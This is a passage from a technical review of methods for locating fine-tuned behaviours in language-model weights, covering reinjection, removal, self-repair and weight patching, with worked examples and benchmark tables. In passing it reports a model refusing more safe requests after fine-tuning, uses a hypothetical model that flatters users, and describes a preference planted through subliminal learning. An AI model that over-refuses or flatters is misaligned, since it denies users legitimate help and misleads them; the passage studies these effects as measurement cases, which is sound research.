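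A single average would hide differences between benchmarks. After Qwen3.5-4B was trained on a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, its average score over the nine benchmarks rose from 64.0 to 72.7 percent, but its accuracy on competition maths fell from 53.2 to 47.0 percent.

Methods also differ in how much of the fine-tune they undo, not only in which part. To separate the two, the paper set each method to keep about half of the Frobenius norm of the fine-tuning difference. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B after training on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

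| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| Halving the whole difference | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Keeping the largest entries | 92.7 | 87.4 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Dropping random entries | 92.4 | 87.1 | 47.3 | 79.7 |
| Keeping the largest singular components | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

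With the size held roughly equal, differences between the methods' results reflect which part of the fine-tuning difference each one keeps. That choice hardly affects GSM8K performance. All four methods, including the one that drops entries at random, restore it to between 90 and 93 percent, so its recovery isn't evidence that any of them located the damage to maths.

The choice matters much more for the gains. Only keeping the largest singular components preserves nearly all the improvement on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which suggests those components contain most of what produced it. The same method recovers the least on ARC-Challenge, so some of the damage is probably in the large components too.

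The match in size was imperfect, because the random method kept only 35 percent of the norm. The comparison also covered just two combinations of model and task, with one training run each. In the second combination, the singular-component method kept 43 percent of the norm and again had the best balance between recovery and preservation.

### When the behaviour score misleads

The HellaSwag result may reflect the model learning to give its answer in the expected form, rather than a better grasp of everyday situations. All seven fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, on subjects from medicine to logic, raised its HellaSwag accuracy from 51 percent to between 85 and 88 percent. Seven different subjects are unlikely to have taught the same amount of common sense.

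The collapse on GSM8K after medical training is suspicious for a similar reason. The same model solved almost none of the school problems in GSM8K but still solved 26 percent of competition maths problems, which are usually much harder. A loss of arithmetic ability does not easily explain that result.

David and colleagues report an even clearer case. With an update trained on correctly matched reasoning, their model scored 81 percent on GSM8K but 1.1 percent on multiple-choice questions in high-school maths, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. The multiple-choice test required a letter within 32 tokens. The update was trained on worked solutions, so the model probably began to write one and ran out of tokens. Six of the study's seven harder maths tests had this format. On the seventh, which allowed 1,024 tokens and a free-form answer, the model kept 85 percent of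 the base model's accuracy.

The experimenter can detect such failures by recording how many answers have a valid form and how many reach the length limit. Accuracy among the valid answers also helps, but it can overstate the ability of a model that gives valid answers only to easy questions. A better check compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, which doesn't require it to write anything. If a piece raises the share of valid answers but doesn't improve the results of this comparison, it has restored the answer format.

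Answer length can also affect a score when there is no limit, because graders may mistake longer answers for better ones. To help separate length from quality, researchers can report the average answer length for the piece and its shuffled copies, and compare answers of similar length.

Tests of refusal should measure how often the model refuses safe requests as well as harmful ones. *Spectral Unforgetting* found that after Qwen3.5-4B was trained on a question-answering task, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 97 to 100 percent, while its refusals of safe requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 2.8 to 15.6 percent. The model had become more inclined to refuse in general, although the result on harmful requests alone would suggest that it had become slightly safer. A piece that restores refusals should therefore restore them for harmful requests without making the model refuse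 more safe ones.

Fewer refusals do not always mean more harmful answers either, since a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer that is no use to an attacker. After training on Winogrande, the same model refused 81 percent of harmful requests, down from 96 percent, but a separate score for how harmful its answers were, measured on different prompts, stayed at 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

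Judge models, here versions of GPT-4o, read the answers and produced these safety scores. Such scores can make a recovery of general function look like the return of a trait. Suppose a stripped model writes coherent answers only 20 percent of the time, and half of those flatter the user. The judge counts gibberish as not flattering, so the measured rate of flattery is 10 percent. If a piece raises coherence to 90 percent and half of the coherent answers still flatter, the measured rate rises to 45 percent, and the piece will easily beat its shuffled copies even though the rate among coherent answers hasn't changed. Scoring coherence separately reveals this error. To check whether the judge's coherence and trait scores can be trusted, people can label a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

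## Is the piece needed, and does it act alone?

Reinjection shows whether a piece is sufficient to bring a behaviour back. To test whether it is necessary, the experimenter has to remove only that piece from the intact model.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) draw the same distinction for activations. Copying activations from a normal run into a disrupted one shows which are "sufficient to restore" the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are "necessary to maintain" it. Neither result implies the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, offers both directions as standard settings. The two directions are easy to mix up. The text of a review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), matches each one to the right conclusion, but one of its captions swaps them.

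### Crossing reinjection with removal

Removing a piece r from the intact model leaves the weights W − r. The share of the gap that this opens is

removal loss(r) = [m(W) − m(W − r)] / [m(W) − m(B)].

The necessity score is 0 if the intact model scores just as well without the piece, and 1 if its score falls to that of the stripped model. This test needs a control too, because almost any large change damages a working model. The experimenter can subtract shuffled copies of the piece from the intact model and check that this lowers the score less than subtracting the piece itself.

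Judging both results against their controls gives four possible outcomes:

| | Removal costs much | Removal costs little |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinjection restores much** | The piece is sufficient and necessary, so it is the main carrier for this score | The piece is sufficient, but other pieces can replace it |
| **Reinjection restores little** | The piece is necessary, but only works with others | The piece has no role, or both tests have missed it |

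The chart classifier described in the first section belongs in the top right. One set of fine-tuning changes preserved most of the gain on its own, but undoing it did not reduce accuracy.

Removal and reinjection are linked. The model W − r still contains every other piece, so removing r gives the same model as reinjecting all the others at once. It follows that

removal loss(r) = 1 − restoration(R − r).

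A piece is therefore necessary only to the extent that the rest of the residual is insufficient.

### Duplicates and partners

In the earlier example of a signal with a threshold, two pieces are duplicates if each supplies the whole signal and partners if each supplies half. Suppose the stripped model scores 30, the intact model scores 80, and the residual consists of two pieces, A and B.

| | Score with A | Score with B | Score with both | Restoration of A | Removal loss of A |
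|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Partners | 30 | 30 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent pieces | 55 | 55 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who only removes single pieces would miss two that duplicate each other, and one who only reinjects single pieces would miss two that work only together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first case as an OR gate, which needs only one of its inputs, and the second as an AND gate, which needs both.

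Partners are likely in neural networks because signals pass through one matrix after another, which multiplies their effects. Take a single signal that passes through two weights. In the stripped model these are b₁ and b₂, and the two pieces add r₁ and r₂. The intact model's output exceeds the stripped model's by

(b₂ + r₂)(b₁ + r₁) − b₂b₁ = b₂r₁ + r₂b₁ + r₂r₁.

The last term appears only when both pieces are present. If all four numbers are 1, the gap is 3 and each piece alone closes a third of it, so closing the final third requires both. If b₁ and b₂ are 0, only the last term contributes to the gap, so neither piece closes any of it alone.

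Activation patching can hide this dependence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize" even if the head is damaged, because the restored value already includes the head's effect. But if stripping had also damaged the head, reinjecting the neuron's weights would not be enough, because "Nobel" would not reach the neuron.

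If experimenters test one piece at a time, the rule that a piece must beat its shuffled copies therefore misses carriers that act jointly. Adding the removal test catches both partners in the table, but not every joint carrier. Suppose a behaviour needs either A and B together or C and D together. No single piece restores it and no single removal harms it, so all four pieces fall in the bottom right of the first table.

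A simple measure separates duplicates from partners:

interaction(A, B) = restoration(A + B) − restoration(A) − restoration(B).

When pieces are added, their interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. It is −1 for the duplicates, +1 for the partners and 0 for the independent pieces. The signs reverse when pieces are removed. Removing either duplicate leaves the behaviour intact but removing both destroys it, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses. Removing either partner already destroys the behaviour, so the joint loss is less than the sum.

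*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) builds on an earlier study of a model trained on single-cell data. In that study, removing two features of the same biological pathway together had less effect than the sum of the single removals in all 20 pairs. The later paper tested all seven combinations of features in each of eight triplets and reports that the shortfall grew with the third feature. It calls this redundancy, but removing pure duplicates together would have had a larger effect than the sum, so the features may instead depend on one another or feed into the same later features.

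### Testing pieces together

The most direct remedy is to reinject parts in pairs. A residual divided into 30 layers has 435 pairs, and one divided into 200 pieces has 19,900, which also makes the correction for multiple tests much stricter. Testing every combination is realistic only for a few parts, since 30 layers have more than a billion combinations. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested all 31 combinations in sets of five attention heads.

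Pairs also need a different control, one that shuffles a single member at a time. Suppose A carries the behaviour alone and C is useless. Together they restore as much of the behaviour as A does alone, and far more than a control that shuffles both, so C appears to contribute. Shuffling only C shows that it doesn't, because the result stays the same. If the pair needed both members, shuffling either one would destroy the effect.

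Testing larger groups of layers can save work. The experimenter reinjects each half of the layers in turn, then keeps halving whichever group restores the behaviour. If only one of 32 layers carries the behaviour, this takes five rounds of two reinjections each. If a group restores the behaviour but neither half does, the split has separated layers that are needed together, and the search has to continue with both halves in place.

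Cumulative reinjection adds the pieces back one at a time, keeps the earlier ones in place, and records the score after each addition. It needs only one reinjection per piece, but the credit each piece gets depends on the order. With duplicates, the first one added gets all the credit, and with partners, the second does. Choosing the most helpful piece at each step does not solve this, because adding the first partner does not improve the score, so there is no reason to choose it.

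The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, removes the dependence on order by averaging over it. For each piece, the experimenter takes the gain from adding it to whatever pieces came earlier in a random order, then averages this gain over many orders. If v(S) is the restoration of a set of pieces S, the value of piece i is

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

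where S is the set of pieces that precede i. With two duplicates, A gains 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. With two partners it gains 0 and then 1, and the value is again 0.5. The method therefore finds both kinds of joint carrier but doesn't tell them apart, for which the experimenter still needs the interaction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, cite Neuron Shapley (2020) as an earlier method that averages in this way over many combinations of neurons.

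| Method, for 30 pieces | Reinjections | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece alone | 30 | Misses partners |
| Every pair | 435 | Misses groups of three or more |
| Cumulative, in one order | 30 | Credit depends on the order |
| Cumulative, best piece at each step | 465 | Can overlook partners |
| Shapley value, 100 random orders | About 3,000 | Values are estimates |
| Every combination | More than 1 billion | Not feasible |

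These counts leave out the shuffled controls. For the Shapley value, a fair control adds a shuffled copy of each piece to the same preceding pieces, which roughly doubles the count. With 100 orders, a piece that gains 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 0.05. That may not be precise enough when there are many duplicates, because ten pieces that could each restore the whole behaviour share the credit and get only 0.1 each.

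### An algorithm spread over many components

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) gives an extreme example of components that work only when many of them are present. Xu trained small transformers, with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, to do three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97, and all of them learned to answer almost perfectly. Xu then subtracted the initial weights from the final weights, split each matrix of the difference into singular components and kept only the largest ones.

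Keeping the top 50 components of every matrix preserved about 88 percent of the squared Frobenius norm, but accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 percent. According to Xu, accuracy recovers at 80 to 100 components per matrix, although some models were already far above chance at 64. This amounts to adding components back cumulatively, largest first, in all the matrices of the transformer layers at once, while leaving the embeddings and output layers in their trained state. Testing each component alone would almost certainly have failed.

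With 64 components, the medium-sized model scored 87 percent when trained with the weakest weight decay and 3 percent with the strongest, although the singular values were about equally spread out in both cases. So a set of components' share of the squared size is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour the set restores.

Xu concludes that the remaining 12 percent contains the information needed for the task. But Xu did not test the small components without the large ones, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that the large components are insufficient on their own. Truncation also introduced errors into 12 or 24 matrices at once, and such errors can build up from layer to layer. Adding shuffled copies of the small components to the truncated model would not fully separate the effects of missing information from those of accumulated errors, but truncating a single matrix would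 show how much of the failure comes from damaging all the matrices together.

Dividing the same weights differently produced a very different result. Xu used checkpoints saved during training to find directions in which all the matrices had changed together. Five such directions restored accuracy to between 93 and 99 percent. Removing any one of the first three damaged all three kinds of arithmetic, so they were necessary but not specific to one task. The experiments covered only small models and modular arithmetic, and language models may store what they learn differently.

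### Compensation after removal

In the two-piece example, both duplicates are always active. In real models, the remaining parts may also change what they do after a part is removed. This is called self-repair, and it makes the removed part look less important than it was.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters compensates for a disrupted layer when completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduced the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. At middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70 percent of the drop in the answer's score. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly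 switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the right token's logit with how far that logit fell when they replaced the head's output. If the head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose. Possibly 30 percent of the effect came from the model's final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda thought the rest was unlikely to have a single explanation.

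The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Gong and colleagues report that removing all three lowers the logit margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution. Removing the three main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as expected when components duplicate each other's function.

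If a backup head does nothing while the main heads are present, removing it from the intact model won't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This takes 284 evaluations, whereas testing every pair of heads in the model would take 10,296. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they ranked heads by the effect of removing them from the intact model. When they first removed three different heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the ranking depended on which heads were removed first, not just on how much damage their removal did.

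The same procedure works for weights. After a piece passes the reinjection test, the experimenter can remove it from the intact model and test which other pieces the model then depends on. This requires a first piece to start from, and it may work less well for other mechanisms. Across twelve tests of various mechanisms, the ranking's agreement with a separate measure of repair was usually positive but averaged only 0.12.

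### Is ablation a dose?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair involves no new activity. Suppose a score of 12 is made up of 10 from a main component, 8 from other sources and −6 from a counterweight, a later component that always subtracts 60 percent of the main component's contribution. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's −6, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. The network seems to have repaired the other 6 units, but the counterweight is following the same rule as before.

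A full removal cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because it tests only one strength of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a dose λ, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For each later component they fitted the line

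contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose and γ is the slope. A counterweight has a negative slope, so its contribution rises as the main signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a loss would give a bend rather than a line.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 had positive slopes and passed the main signal on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted each component's contribution at two new doses, with a typical error of 9 percent of that component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

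On this view, the usual ablation methods don't control how much they change a component's signal. Setting a neuron to zero may weaken its signal, reverse it or overshoot, depending on the neuron's normal range for that prompt. Two studies that ablate the same component in different ways can therefore find different amounts of compensation.

The evidence covers one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because those components write words related to truth or falsehood. It also does not rule out real backups. Gong's backup heads helped the right answer before the removal and more so afterwards, a pattern that a line with a negative slope can also describe. The two papers differ mainly over whether the removal activates a backup or the backup responds as it always has. In both accounts, the damage from removing one component understates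 that component's contribution.

Counterweights also affect reinjection. Suppose the stripped model in the numerical example contains only the various sources worth 8, which puts it 4 below the intact model. Reinjecting the main component without its counterweight raises the score to 18, a restoration of 10/4, or 2.5. A restoration far above 1 is a reason to look for a missing counterweight. The experimenter can vary the dose in removal too, by subtracting a quarter, a half and three quarters of the piece. A score that falls steadily suggests a fixed balance, while one that holds and then drops suggests that other parts cover the loss up to a limit. A behaviour with a threshold would also hold and then drop.

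### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

Removing a piece may not remove the information it carried. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this for probes, simple classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's activations. Researchers often delete the direction a probe uses and take the loss of accuracy to measure how much the model needs the variable.

Jiang's counterexample uses two activations, h = (y, y), which hold the same variable twice. Suppose the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. The variable remains available in both cases, so neither a large drop in accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs it.

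Jiang trained small networks on sequence-tracking tasks, such as detecting whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted the direction a linear probe had found, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then repeated this cycle until no linear probe beat chance, up to a limit of 100 times. Deleting a single direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent on two of the three tasks. Deleting the whole set of directions removed between 78 and 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9 percent.

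The larger deletion can also give misleading results. On the third task, which tracks the depth of nested brackets, deleting random sets of 100 directions reduced performance by 31 to 64 percent, because the layer has only 128 dimensions. In larger pretrained models, the variable was usually still partly readable when the limit on deletions was reached. A variable that no linear probe can read may also survive in a nonlinear form.

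For weights, the equivalent of refitting the probe is repeating the search after removing the piece. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits that represent whether something is alive. It deleted the circuit it had found, ran the same search on the remaining connections, and found no strong, compact backup. The paper notes that a backup could still be spread over many connections, or be found only with a different dataset or search objective.

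### Necessary but not transferable

A component can pass tests of removal and restoration without doing what the researcher thinks it does. Quirke studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. A simple classifier could extract task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activations while the model processed the question repaired 82 percent of the damage caused by removing that head.

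To test whether this head carries the instruction to add or subtract, Quirke moved its activations from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activations came from another subtraction question. The head had therefore carried over something general about the source question, not the instruction to add.

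No head or group of heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred its computation cleanly. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The method can detect some transfers, since it recovered a known task signal in Qwen when the new prompt left the task open, raising success from 27 to 80 percent. The same signal failed to transfer when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task, which is closer to the head experiments. Quirke therefore does not claim that transferable signals are absent.

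Restoring a head's activations in the question they came from is like putting a piece back into the model it was removed from. In both cases the rest of the model already fits what the experimenter puts back, so a successful repair shows that the part works in that setting, but not which step of the computation it performs.

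## Is the behaviour stored in the piece or only passed through it?

Suppose a fine-tuned model flatters its users. Weights in layer 3 detect the user's opinion and write a signal into the residual stream, weights in layer 15 strengthen that signal, and weights in layer 30 turn it into words of agreement. Damaging any one of these sets of weights stops the flattery, and repairing the damage restores it. Only the weights in layer 3 distinguish an opinion from other sentences, but all three sets could outperform their shuffled copies, because a shuffled copy would not write, strengthen or read that particular signal.

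### A chain of three weights

A simplified example with one weight per part shows how an experimenter could tell these parts apart. The writer has weight w, the amplifier a and the reader c, and the output for a sentence that contains an opinion is w × a × c. In the fine-tuned model all three weights are 2, so the signal is 2 after the writer, 4 after the amplifier and 8 at the output.

Suppose fine-tuning changed only the writer, which had a weight of 1 in the base model, so the base model outputs 4. Activation patching runs both models on the same sentence and copies a part's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Weight swapping copies the part's weight instead.

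| Part | Output after copying its activation | Output after copying its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 8 | 8 |
| Amplifier | 8 | 4 |
| Reader | 8 | 4 |

Activation patching restores the full output at every part, because each copied value already includes the effect of the changed writer. Weight swapping restores the full output only at the writer, because the models differ only there.

However, the part that weight swapping identifies may not hold the information. If fine-tuning had changed only the amplifier, weight swapping would identify the amplifier, even though the ability to recognise opinions lies in a writer that both models share.

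Weight swapping is also less informative when fine-tuning changes every part. If all three weights are 1 in the base model, its output is 1, and swapping any one of them raises the output to 2. Suppose the model flatters whenever the output reaches 2. Each weight then restores the flattery completely, and the output gives no clue to which part does what. The signal between the parts does:

| Model | After the writer | After the amplifier | Output |
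|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the new writer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the new amplifier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the new reader | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### Weight Patching

Weight Patching, a method from Sun and colleagues, combines a weight swap with a measurement inside the network. The main experiments use the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. The tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or without commas.

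The measurement needs a reference point, which Sun and colleagues call an anchor. They ran the tuned model on the same texts with and without the instruction, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences. This gave one direction in the residual stream for each layer. They added each direction to the base model's activations and kept the layer where this recovered the most accuracy, which was always in the middle or later part of the network. The anchor score F measures how closely a model's activations at that layer match the direction.

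They then took one component c, either an attention head or a single MLP neuron, and copied its weights from the tuned model into the base model. The prompt stayed the same. The component's score is

E(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)].

This is the restoration formula, with the base model as the stripped model and the anchor score as the behaviour score. It averages one ratio per prompt, so prompts where the two models barely differ could dominate the average, as the run with the smallest gap did in an earlier example.

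On three graphics cards, testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues therefore screened neurons with an estimate. It multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient, which is how fast the anchor score rises with that weight, and adds up the products. The estimate took less than half a minute, but its top 1,000 neurons included 80 percent of the exact test's top 1,000 in the smaller model and only 49 percent in the larger one.

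On the task of writing in capitals, weight swaps identified mainly neurons in early layers, while activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers. Removing a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the instruction signal, and that the heads gather it and pass it on. Consistent with this, the heads attended more to the instruction than did the same heads in the base model or randomly chosen heads.

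A third group of components acts after the anchor, so the anchor score cannot measure its effect. For this group, Sun and colleagues measured how close each component brought the base model's next-word probabilities to those of the tuned model. Late neurons mattered most, and the model needed them to carry out the instruction.

No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of them made it collapse abruptly. The important neurons were easier to identify from their input weights than from their output weights. This suggests that instruction tuning worked more by changing what the neurons respond to than by changing what they write.

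The line between sources and later stages is less certain than this description implies. In the chain of three weights, restoring either the writer or the amplifier raises the score of an anchor placed after the amplifier. An early neuron that raises the anchor score may therefore be amplifying a signal that the base model already writes. Sun and colleagues call these neurons candidates for reasons like this, and note that the answer depends on the size of the components tested.

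They also worked backwards from the 20 leading heads to find the neurons whose weight changes most supported those heads. The average overlap between these neurons and those found by weight swapping was 34 to 37 percent, depending on the model. But both rankings use the same weight changes and the same anchor score, which accounts for some of the overlap.

A better check uses the model's answers. Giving the base model the tuned weights of only the top 5 percent of components recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions. Components chosen by weight swapping did better than those chosen by activation patching. As in Zhang's experiment, the controls were other components rather than shuffled copies, so they do not test whether the arrangement of the weights matters.

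### Checking the locations by merging models

Sun and colleagues also used the component scores to merge models fine-tuned for code, instructions and maths. For each component, they combined the three models' weight changes in proportion to the component's scores for those skills. If a neuron scores 0.3 for instructions and 0.1 for maths, three quarters of its merged change comes from the instruction model and one quarter from the maths model.

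This method had the best average over six benchmarks in three of the four combinations tested. When it merged the code and instruction models, it averaged 37.8, compared with 34.5 for the next best method. The advantage came from IFEval, where the merged model scored 54.0. A simple average of the two models scored 40.3, and the instruction model alone scored 35.5. On the other five benchmarks taken together, another method did better in each of the three combinations where this one had the best overall average.

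One would expect a gain concentrated on instruction following if the scores had found the right components for it. But the merging rule may also help just because it lets a single model dominate many components, which avoids blending conflicting changes. Shuffling the scores among the components before merging would distinguish between these explanations. If the gain survived the shuffle, it would not be evidence that the scores had found the right components.

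### Swapping weights one token at a time

Weight Patching and the earlier grafts in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* both change a component for the entire prompt. Neither method shows where in the prompt the model uses the changed weights.

A transformer normally applies the same weights at every position. Dynamic weight grafting, a technique from 2025, lets an experimenter process some tokens with the fine-tuned weights and the rest with the original ones.

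Suppose a model has learned from fine-tuning that the invented actor Ana Ruiz starred in a film with Tom Hale, and the prompt is "Ana Ruiz starred in a film with". If we apply the fine-tuned weights only to the tokens of her name, the model must attach the fact to the name while reading it to answer correctly. If we apply them only to the last token, the model must look up the fact just before answering.

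Experiments of this kind found both routes. In some cases either route was enough, and in others the model needed both. With neither, it could not retrieve the fact. The late route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older models GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Activation patching is badly suited to finding two such routes because replacing the residual stream at the last token also replaces whatever the model has already carried over from the name.

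One experiment separated the fact from the general skill of answering such questions. It used a third model that had learned the skill but not the fact, because it was fine-tuned on sentences of the same form about other people. At the last token, the experiment combined this model's attention weights with the MLPs and attention output matrices of the model that had learned the fact. The combination recovered much of the accuracy in Gemma and less in Llama 3. This suggests that part of the attention mechanism is used for all such questions, while the other matrices supply the particular fact. The experiments used invented facts and fairly small models, so knowledge of real facts in larger models may work differently.

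An experimenter could also reinject a piece at only some tokens. Suppose the piece restores 0.60 of the gap when present at every token, 0.55 when present only at the name, and 0.05 when present only at the last token. The model then uses the piece mainly while reading the name. This does not show whether the piece writes the fact or amplifies a trace of it, since either could happen while the model reads the name.

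### Where the weights change and where the behaviour changes

Measuring how far each layer's weights moved in training is much quicker than swapping them, but the layers that moved most need not be the ones that matter. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 64-layer model with 32 billion parameters to write programs. One version earned a reward if its program passed tests with small inputs, and the other only if it passed every test. On hard problems, the version with the lenient reward wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while the strict version wrote more that gave wrong answers. Both solved about the same number of problems.

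The difference between the two sets of weights was spread almost evenly across layers. Each layer accounted for close to 1/64 of the total squared difference, except the first two, which differed less. Within each layer, the difference was also spread over many directions, with the ten largest singular components accounting for only 10 to 19 percent of it. Zheng and colleagues then stitched the two versions together, taking some layers from one and the rest from the other.

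| Layers exchanged | Share of layers | Share of the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 25% | Almost none |
| 48–63 | 25% | Almost none |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | About half |
| 16–47 | 50% | All, or slightly more |

Swapping the middle layers worked in both directions, making the strict version behave like the lenient one and the lenient version like the strict one. The outer layers served as a control for size, since they held nearly half of the weight difference but swapping them hardly changed how often programs ran out of time. Every stitched model still solved between 32.8 and 37.4 percent of the hard problems, so general damage cannot explain the result.

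Both versions came from the same starting model, but the experiment did not compare either version with that model. It therefore locates what makes one version favour faster programs than the other does. The knowledge of how to write fast programs may lie in weights the two versions share.

The change is not always spread evenly across layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model changed least, and the change grew steadily after the midpoint. An experimenter going only by the size of the change would search the last layers of that model, but would have no reason to prefer the middle layers of the programming model.

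Large differences in activations are a poor guide to where the weights changed. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a maths version of Qwen2.5-7B with the general version, channel by channel. A channel is one dimension of a layer's activations together with the weights attached to it. The 1 percent of channels whose activations differed most overlapped by only 3.8 to 5.6 percent with the 1 percent whose weights changed most, compared with the 1 percent overlap expected by chance.

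The paper suggests that the channels with large activation differences matter for the ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained them well. The chain of three weights offers another explanation. When only the writer's weight changes, the two models' activations differ by 1 at the writer, 2 at the amplifier and 4 at the reader, so the largest difference appears at a part whose weight did not change.

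### A preference for pandas

In most models, nobody knows for certain which weights hold a trait. Masud and Shefa (*Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, 2026) studied a model in which one layer certainly learned nothing about the trait. They used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. A teacher model, told to prefer pandas, continued sequences of numbers, and Masud and Shefa fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results. They trained every transformer layer but left the output layer, which converts the final activations into scores for each token, unchanged.

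When asked for their favourite animal, the two students gave "panda" probabilities of 53 and 56 percent. The base model gave it about 17 percent, as did two controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Masud and Shefa then compressed only the output layer, to 3 bits per weight. The students' probabilities fell to 41 and 42 percent, while those of the other models stayed at about 17. Compressing a layer that had learned nothing about pandas therefore removed about a third of the students' extra preference.

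Compressing the output layer can weaken a preference even if fine-tuning never changed that layer. The score for "panda" is u·h, where u is the output layer's list of weights for that token and h is the final activation vector. Fine-tuning leaves u alone but changes h to h + d, which adds u·d to the score. Compression changes u to u + e, so fine-tuning now adds (u + e)·d. If e·d is negative, the students lose some of the preference, but the base model does not, because its activations lack d. The preference also depends on the other animals' scores, which compression changes in the same way.

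The output layer's status as a carrier candidate therefore depends on which weight residual is used. If the residual is the fine-tuning difference, the output layer's piece is exactly zero, so there is nothing to reinject. If the residual is what compression removed, the output layer has a piece, and putting it back after compressing that layer restores a third of the preference. This piece could well pass the reinjection test, and the steady results in the base model and controls would make it look specific to the trait, but it would still be wrong to say that it stores the preference.

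Compressing the whole model to 4 bits changed the preference less predictably. With a method called HQQ, the gap between the students and the controls grew to 1.33 and 1.40 times its original size. Masud and Shefa also shuffled HQQ's rounding errors within groups of 64 weights and added them to the uncompressed models. Across four shuffles, the gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original size.

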